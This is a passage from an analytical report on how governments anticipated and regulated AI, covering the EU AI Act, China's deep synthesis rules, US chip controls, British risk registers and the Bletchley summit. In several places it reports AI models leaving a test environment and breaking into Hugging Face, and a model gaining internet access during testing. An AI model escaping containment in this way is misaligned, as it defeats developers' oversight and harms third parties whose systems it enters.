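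ChatGPT made that delay harder to defend. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed direct duties for "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt. Shortly before the final talks, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish presidency's approach to these models. France had reversed the direction of its own presidency's 2022 draft, and by then it had a prominent language-model company, Mistral. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a draft from 6 December 2023, exempted openly available models from most of the duties. Negotiators reached a deal two days later.

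The EU AI Act, which the European Union (2024) published in July 2024, made AI models themselves subject to regulation. Its *Article 3* extends the term "provider" to anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model. Whatever the model's purpose, these developers must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

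Developers have further duties, including testing and incident reports, if their model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is itself a forecast, because it assumes that the models with the most computation will be the most capable. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ operations, was far below it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

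6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as several leading American models of the time. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, a power it needs if developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation.

### The rules in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).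 The office's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Gao, a journalist at the Chinese news service Yicai, reports in *EU AI Regulation Enters the Stage of Substantive Enforcement* (2026) that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead members on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Cornelißen, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The 2021 proposal for the Act dealt with products on the market, so it would have suited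 models that caused harm during testing poorly.

The EU can already enforce duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. But it has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which made up most of that proposal, to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### China's rules on machine-made text

China regulated programs that write and converse before the EU did. In January 2022 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on "deep synthesis", the use of deep learning and similar methods to create text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Stanford University's DigiChina project translated the draft as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022).

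The regulator adopted the final rules on 3 November 2022 and dated them 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's release. The notice announcing them, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), went online on 11 December. People outside the government therefore saw the final version only after ChatGPT was out, although they could have read the draft ten months earlier.

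The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) list "question-and-answer dialogues" among the technologies they cover. If a service imitates a person in conversation or writing and might mislead the public, its provider must label the output clearly. Providers must also verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the system's outputs, and report illegal content. These provisions describe a service like ChatGPT more closely than anything in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

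The Chinese regulator, however, mostly wanted to control information. It worried about fake news, fraud, damage to the nation's image and who could publish what. It did not consider what else a conversational system might be able to do, such as write software or help with research.

The deep synthesis rules also define training data as "annotated or benchmark datasets", which shows that the drafters had older systems in mind, since language models don't need such labels. JASON had also assumed in 2017 that training data would be labelled. China's regulator published a separate draft on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, so it evidently didn't consider the deep synthesis rules sufficient.

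### Public money for large models

Public spending on language models before ChatGPT is stronger evidence of foresight than labelling rules, since a government that pays for a model presumably expects it to be useful. China's science ministry and the Beijing city government helped set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In June 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model that worked with both text and images. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, though it used only some of them for any given input. Officials in Beijing were therefore backing large general models within about a year of GPT-3.

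From March to July 2022, an international group of researchers used the French public supercomputer Jean Zay to train BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Germany's economics ministry gave about €14 million to OpenGPT-X, a project that started in January 2022 to build European language models. As its name indicates, the project was a response to OpenAI's GPT models. It released a model with seven billion parameters in November 2024, when companies were spending far more than €14 million to train a single model.

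A German industry association asked for much more, a national computing centre for large models. Its feasibility study, supported by the economics ministry, estimated the cost at several hundred million euros. The association published the study in January 2023, when it was already much easier to make the case for language models to ministers.

Britain was slower. Its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 promised a review of whether the country had enough computing capacity for AI but committed no money to a national language model. In March 2023 the review recommended buying at least 3,000 advanced AI chips for researchers. The next month the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models.

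Naver, the private company that runs South Korea's main search engine, announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model with 204 billion parameters, in May 2021. The science ministry did not publish a national plan for very large models until April 2023. South Korea's early start is therefore better evidence of what Naver expected than of what the government expected.

### The chip controls of October 2022

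On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. Exporters needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The restrictions make little sense unless large-scale computing matters greatly to national power, so they amount to an implicit forecast.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had made nearly the same point three weeks earlier, when he said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He was speaking at an event run by the successor to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had made a similar recommendation.

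The department's stated reasons were mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says China was using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It also mentions the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, and AI surveillance that ignored human rights. Officials noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but their explanation does not mention language models.

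The technical limits fit large-scale AI better than the stated reasons do. The rule covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also reached 4,800 on this measure:

trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training language models at the time, can do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992. Physical simulations, including those of nuclear explosions, usually need 64-bit numbers. The A100 can do 19.5 trillion operations a second on those, which gives 19.5 × 64 = 1,248. It exceeded the limit because of its speed at the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use.

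The limit on data exchange also suggests that officials were thinking of very large systems. A big model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide it among hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. The chips in supercomputers for weapons research do the same, but the rule restricted those machines separately. The officials probably expected large neural networks to be important, but nothing they published shows whether they expected these networks to analyse satellite images, steer drones or write essays.

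Nvidia soon got around the limit on data exchange by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which could do nearly the same AI calculations as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. They were legal to sell until October 2023, when the department dropped the data-exchange test. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and wrote its software to cope with the slower links. American officials were right that chips would matter but overestimated how much slower links would hold back a good engineering team.

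It is harder to say whether the officials were right that computing would decide who led in AI. American companies were still some months ahead in late 2026, but they were already ahead in October 2022 and might have stayed ahead without the controls. Some of the best evidence that the controls had an effect comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

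### China's plan for 2030

In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan set goals for three dates, including leading the world in AI by 2030.

| Date | Goal for the technology | Goal for the core AI industry | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan a year | Industry goal met; no Chinese language model matched GPT-3 in 2020 |
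| 2025 | Major advances in theory, and world-leading in some technologies | More than 400 billion yuan | Both largely met |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan | Not yet due |

Officials put China's core AI industry at more than 500 billion yuan in 2023, which met the target two years early, though the total depends heavily on which companies they count. The 2025 goal for technology was modest, since China aimed to lead in only some areas. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model and was free to download. By the end of 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese, so China led in at least that area.

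These results provide little evidence of the State Council's ability to forecast. A government sets a target to change what happens rather than to predict it, and may choose an ambitious one to motivate officials and attract investors. The State Council did not say how likely it thought success was. China could miss the 2030 target without having misjudged anything, or meet it because of developments nobody anticipated in 2017.

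The State Council's forecasts are implicit in the technologies it chose for its July 2017 plan. These included big data analysis, groups of machines that work together, systems that combine people and machines, and autonomous vehicles and robots. Natural language processing was one item among many, and the plan gave no special priority to language models, the AI technology China became best known for in 2025. The list was reasonable for its time, since Google's researchers had described the transformer only a month earlier. The State Council was right that AI would become a central field of international competition, and it committed itself to that view earlier than most governments.

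### Who saw language models coming

No government body examined here foresaw general-purpose language models before OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, though two came fairly close. In 2016 the White House's science council reported that a single method replacing several specialised ones would be a sign of general AI, but it didn't say which technology might do this. In 2019 the experts in Japan's government survey expected machines to converse and write naturally within about ten years, but the survey's committees listed these as separate abilities.

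After GPT-3, the achievement was to recognise the importance of a technology that already existed. Several public institutions did so one to two years later, before ChatGPT. The Beijing Academy is the strongest case because it had built a large general model by June 2021. Germany and France also deserve credit for supporting such models in 2022, though judging by Germany's budget, its officials seem to have badly underestimated the cost of keeping up. The computer scientists who advised the OECD in December 2021 understood how much GPT-3 had changed machine reading, but the OECD did not publish their views until 2023.

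The Council of the EU deserves credit for recognizing in November 2021 that a system might have no intended purpose, but its first response was to leave such systems out of the law. Its 2022 drafts were somewhat better. China's internet regulator also deserves credit for covering machine conversation and writing in January 2022, although it treated them only as sources of misleading content. The US Commerce Department identified the importance of computing power, which was arguably more useful because the department did not need to know what the largest models would be used for.

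The European Commission had less excuse than JASON or the State Council for missing these systems. When the Commission published its proposal, GPT-3 had been public for eleven months and companies were already building products on it.

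## Risk registers, extreme-risk reviews and the politics that followed

Planners use risk registers to decide which emergencies to prepare for. The registers are therefore better evidence of whether officials thought AI could cause a disaster than research budgets or chip controls, which show what officials thought AI would be good for. Britain has published a register since 2008, with editions shortly before and after ChatGPT's release.

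### How a danger gets into the register

The public register is based on the classified National Security Risk Assessment. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), officials consult departments, scientists and industry to identify serious risks, and each risk has a department responsible for assessing it. That department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after highly unlikely versions are excluded. In the current pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill.

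The department then scores the scenario for likelihood. A score of 5 means a chance above 25%, 4 means 5 to 25%, 3 means 1 to 5%, 2 means 0.2 to 1%, and 1 means anything lower. It also scores seven kinds of impact, including deaths, lost services and economic damage, and combines them into a single score of up to 5.

Likelihood here means the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a fixed period. That period was two years until officials reviewed the method for the 2022 assessment and extended it to five years for accidents and natural hazards. They kept two years for deliberate attacks because those threats change much faster, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

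The review also removed "chronic" risks, which are long-term problems that gradually wear down the economy or society. The register now covers only "acute" risks, meaning distinct events that need an emergency response.

### A worked case: losing control of an AI system

Suppose that in the summer of 2022 an official had proposed an entry on developers losing control of a powerful AI system. The official would have had to answer these questions:

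1. Is it an emergency? It would be if a system escaped overnight and shut down power stations. But people could also lose control slowly, by leaving more and more decisions to machines, and nobody could name the day on which to call the emergency services. That version is a chronic risk, so it gets no entry.
2. What is the reasonable worst case? Officials used 25,000 pieces of data in the 2022 assessment, but no disaster of this kind had ever happened. Without past cases, experts have little basis for agreeing which versions are too unlikely to include.
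3. Is it an accident or an attack? For attacks, planners weigh the attacker's intent and ability against the target's weaknesses. A terrorist who uses AI fits this method. A system pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it does not, and it would be an odd sort of accident, because it might work around the safeguards.
4. How likely is it within the period?

The last question has a rough numerical answer. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. If the yearly chance stays the same over those 78 years, the chance of extinction within *n* years is:

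1 − 0.97^(n/78)

This gives about 0.08% over two years, just under 0.2% over five and 1.2% over thirty. The same forecast therefore scores 1 on the register's scale over two or five years and 3 over thirty. Experts who thought the danger lay mostly in later decades would have given even lower short-term figures. A lesser disaster would be more likely than extinction, but the tournament's 3% isn't enough to work out how much more likely.

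The impact score can't make up for this, because the scale for deaths stops at "more than 1,000". Human extinction gets the same score as a disaster that kills 1,001 people.

The register does include unlikely dangers, such as a fire at a fuel pipeline, which is listed in the 2023 edition with a chance below 0.2%. Planners know what such a fire looks like and who would respond to it, but in 2022 they had no comparable picture of an AI disaster, so novelty was probably a bigger obstacle than likelihood. That obstacle can be overcome. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) later set out 12 concrete scenarios and graded them partly by the level of economic damage that American agencies use to identify events of national importance.

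Planners can also misjudge a new version of a danger they take seriously. Before 2023, British planners based the pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza, expecting a plan for flu to largely work for other respiratory diseases. The public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The government's defence is that no assessment can list every danger, so it plans for consequences that many dangers share. A hospital needs a generator whether a storm or a computer program cuts off its electricity. This works well for dealing with damage, but it does little for prevention, such as getting developers to test models before releasing them.

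### AI in four editions of the register

| Edition | Does AI have its own scored entry? | Where else AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No | Nowhere, although the edition covered long-term risks such as climate change and resistance to antibiotics |
| 2023 | No | A short passage and a box in the pages on chronic risks |
| 2025 | No | The same short passage, and a list of 26 chronic risks |
| 2026 | No | Still a chronic risk, with a warning that it makes cyber attacks faster and easier |

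AI first appeared in the register in 2023, Tech Monitor reported. Officials had finished the underlying assessment in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, so they had to add AI without a risk score. They wrote that it could increase misinformation or, "if handled improperly, reduce economic competitiveness". In the same edition, the government promised to host the first global summit on AI safety.

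The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the government's plan for a central team to monitor AI risks but objected that the government had not included AI among the acute risks, since AI could worsen accidents and cyber attacks. In a briefing paper the same month, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) judged that Britain was "inadequately resilient" to the risks from AI.

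The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) repeats the sentence about misinformation and competitiveness. It also explains that the usual scoring works less well for chronic risks, so officials now assess them separately. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, discusses bias, fraud, lost jobs and an AI arms race, and notes that people might use advanced AI to design biological weapons. Its entry on AI doesn't mention loss of control.

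In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the science department kept a separate AI risk register that included such scenarios, according to a copy of the exchange in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The national register that followed in July added seven risks, including a cyber attack on water supplies and interference in democracy (Defence Online, 2026), but none was about AI itself.

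AI can reasonably stay among the chronic risks, because many of its effects are gradual and spread across every other entry in the register. Departments must now show at each update how chronic risks could make emergencies worse. But in the month the 2026 edition came out, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That was a distinct event with a known victim, much closer to what the register calls an acute risk.

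### What British officials wrote before ChatGPT

British officials did write about extreme AI risk outside the register. The UK's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose goals differ from what people want. It added that such a system would bring "unforeseeable changes" for Britain and the world.

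This was unusually direct for a government in 2021. Four years earlier, JASON had told the Pentagon that most computer scientists considered warnings of this kind uninformed. The British paper described concern about AI safety as "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It also said that AI could disrupt society long before any system "wakes up", which fits the years after 2022 better than most official writing about AGI does.

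But they gave no date or probability for AGI, and noted that since the 1950s people had been promising great things from AI in "about 20 years". The government's "first focus" would be on existing systems. The passage is too vague to be judged right or wrong as a forecast, and is more useful as evidence of what officials were willing to consider.

The strategy's governance chapter ends with ten actions, and the last two deal with extreme risk. One is to coordinate work across government to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", including checking how much technical expertise the government has. The other is to work with national security staff and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Neither has a budget or a deadline.

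Ten weeks later a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The committee's members included the astronomer Martin Rees, who had co-founded a centre at Cambridge University to study threats to human survival. Researchers from that centre also lobbied the government directly. Their *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* argued that pandemics and emerging technologies, including AI, might be an even graver threat than climate change.

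The committee's main advice was to rely less on forecasting particular dangers and more on general preparedness, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*. This is sensible if the next disaster is unpredictable. For AI, it has the same weakness as the planners' defence of the register, because being able to recover from many kinds of shock doesn't make any of them less likely.

The government responded in March 2022 by deferring most decisions to a resilience strategy it was already writing. Officials did draw on the inquiry when they reviewed the risk assessment. That review lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, which improved planning but, by the arithmetic above, would not have changed AI's score.

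The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2022, promised to keep a broad view of threats from AI, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". The phrase appears in both the summary and the chapter on security policy. The strategy also promised that people would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, whatever part AI played in the systems around them.

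The Ministry of Defence set firmer duties than the civilian strategy did. Every major part of the ministry had to respond formally within six months, senior officials would review progress each year, and the strategy would be refreshed after two years. But these duties were mostly about adopting AI. The four immediate priorities were better data, a new AI centre, an approach to safe and responsible use, and plans for the technology. None of them assigned anyone to study existential risk. In the same chapter, officials wrote that AI, as an enabling technology, "is not itself a threat".

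### An American law with a thirty-year horizon

Congress went further than Britain in one respect by making the study of extreme risk a legal duty. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence bill, about two weeks after the release.

The act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk of events that could set back civilisation or end it. They had to obtain expert estimates for the next thirty years. Over that period, the 3% opinion in the worked case would rise from the bottom score to the middle one. The law's list of threats includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden changes in the climate. It refers to "emerging technologies" but doesn't name AI.

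RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024. The assessment had a chapter on AI, in addition to the five threats that the law had named. RAND concluded that the total risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. It treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, and considered the estimates of the risk from AI very uncertain.

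The law also required a plan for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe and an exercise to test it. It created no new agency and gave nobody power over the companies building AI. Its main achievement on AI was to make a federal department commission a serious study, but this came nearly a year after the first summit, when the politics had already changed.

### The companies' warning and the Bletchley summit

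In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training more powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. On 30 May hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In a Lords debate reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a peer noted that the signatories included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

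The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of all three companies six days earlier. In June Sunak announced the summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Few heads of government came. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only national leader from the G7 besides Sunak to attend, and the United States sent its vice-president.

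Before the summit, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* forecast that by 2025 the technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. This was about right, since the clearest harms by then were in fraud, faked images and hacking, which criminals had used for years without language models.

Governments put money and staff into AI safety soon after ChatGPT's release. The £100 million taskforce that Britain announced in April 2023 became the AI Safety Institute in November, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. Congress later allowed the American institute up to $10 million for its first year. The British body, since renamed the AI Security Institute, describes its job in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from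 advanced AI. The Bletchley summit produced a regular scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain commissioned it, and countries that had attended the summit sent members to its advisory panel, according to IISD, a Canadian research organisation.

### The turn towards security and competition

Opinion in Parliament began to shift within months. In February 2024 the Lords communications committee reported that British policy had become "too focused on a narrow view of AI safety", according to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers. The committee wanted more attention to economic opportunities and near-term security. It gave existential risk a "non-zero likelihood" but did not expect it to materialise within three years (by early 2027), a peer said in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

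The larger change came from Washington. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025. The order had required developers to report on their most powerful models. At the Paris summit in February, Vice-President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that week, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

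Britain's institute changed its work less than its new name might suggest. It dropped bias and free speech from its remit but kept the subjects most closely tied to catastrophic risk. A minister listed these in March 2026 as cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and AI that can act autonomously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister also said the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress", which no British minister had said in 2021.

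Official language on AGI hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, despite ChatGPT, a summit and a new government institute. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in December 2025 the government told the Lords there was much uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". The 2021 strategy used nearly the same wording.

### Where the politics stood in late 2026

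By December 2026 catastrophic risk had returned to the centre of American politics. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Transformer, a news site about AI policy, counted three major bills or drafts, all of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. Congress had passed none of them.

The states had acted sooner. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, including cases in which a model evades its developer's control. Britain's public risk register still doesn't score such a loss of control. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

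Companies had also begun to slow their own work. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A week earlier, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a global framework on AI risk within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

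None of this shows that the danger is real, because officials respond to lobbying, newspapers and one another as well as to evidence. In January 2026, for example, Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate on superintelligence by thanking ControlAI, which campaigns on the subject, for help with the speech (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Fairfax then quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The warning carries weight because of who gave it, but it came without published evidence that outsiders could check.

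The House of Lords Library, which briefs members, is more careful. It says experts have identified theoretical ways people could lose control of AI, but that the likelihood and potential harm are uncertain. Cases of models escaping tests are better evidence of the risk than speeches, though a contained break-in is much less serious than a catastrophe.

### Did anyone foresee the politics?

A prediction that governments would act as if AI were dangerous could be right even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. It is also much easier to check than a prediction that AI might be dangerous.

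None of the trend reports, panel studies, surveys and strategies described so far forecast that AI companies would themselves warn of extinction, or that heads of government would meet to discuss it. *Global Trends 2040* listed runaway AI beside nuclear war but did not describe how anyone would respond. The experts in Japan's 2019 survey expected society to agree by 2035 on rules for living with machines, but as part of a stable partnership with them.

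The Ministry of Defence came closest to anticipating the Bletchley summit. It called for international dialogue on "crucial AI-related strategic risks" and thought it critical to talk to potential adversaries as well as allies. China's presence at Bletchley fits that advice quite well. But the ministry's officials were thinking of military accidents and escalation between armed forces, while the summit was mainly about models that private companies were already selling.

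In 2022 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared cards on 17 trends that it thought would matter up to 2050. The card on global technology companies covers political misinformation, competition and harmful content, but the two possible futures it describes are both about tax. In one, countries agree on a minimum rate of corporation tax. In the other, each country taxes digital revenue in its own way. Both are reasonable extensions of the disputes of 2022, but neither includes a company asking governments to regulate it because its product might kill everyone.

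Yet the evidence was public. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was the greatest risk of the century. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and helped to found OpenAI later that year. Even a forecaster who believed neither of them could have anticipated that, if people with these views ran the leading companies and their products became famous, journalists and ministers would ask them about the danger and they would probably repeat their warnings.

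Officials may have missed this partly because they used methods for identifying events and trends, rather than changes in what respectable people are willing to say. Risk registers list hazards such as floods, but not changes in opinion about them. Officials were also used to companies playing down the harm their products did, as tobacco and oil firms had, so it was natural to expect the same of AI companies. Some sceptics still think the companies' warnings were partly meant to advertise how powerful their products were or to invite rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

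### Did the early texts matter?

On a favourable reading, these documents prepared Britain to move first. By the time ChatGPT came out, the government had formally accepted that extreme AI risk was a proper subject for officials, so a minister who raised it in 2023 was building on existing policy. The central risk team that ministers announced in March 2023 resembles the cross-government assessment of long-term risks that the strategy had promised, and the science department's AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios, looks like a later result. Britain hosted a global summit eleven months after ChatGPT's release, which is very fast for diplomacy.

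The other reading is that these were isolated sentences backed by little action. In July 2022, ten months after promising to study catastrophic risks, the government published its plan for regulating AI and asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones. Ian Hogarth, an investor, wrote that when he took charge of the new taskforce in June 2023, the science department had only one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI. The 2021 strategy had promised to check the government's technical expertise, so the government should have found that gap well before he arrived.

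The second reading fits the evidence on money and staff better. Nobody appears to have received a budget for extreme AI risk under the 2021 strategy, while £100 million followed within five months of ChatGPT's release. In the United States, the White House had told the public in 2016 that fears of superintelligent AI should have little influence on policy, yet it announced a safety institute in the same week as Britain. A government evidently could act without an earlier commitment once a famous product and its makers' warnings had made the subject urgent.

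The early texts may still explain why the summit was in England, but Sunak's personal interest and DeepMind's base in London explain it at least as well. Officials have published too little about how they made the decision for anyone to tell which of these causes mattered.
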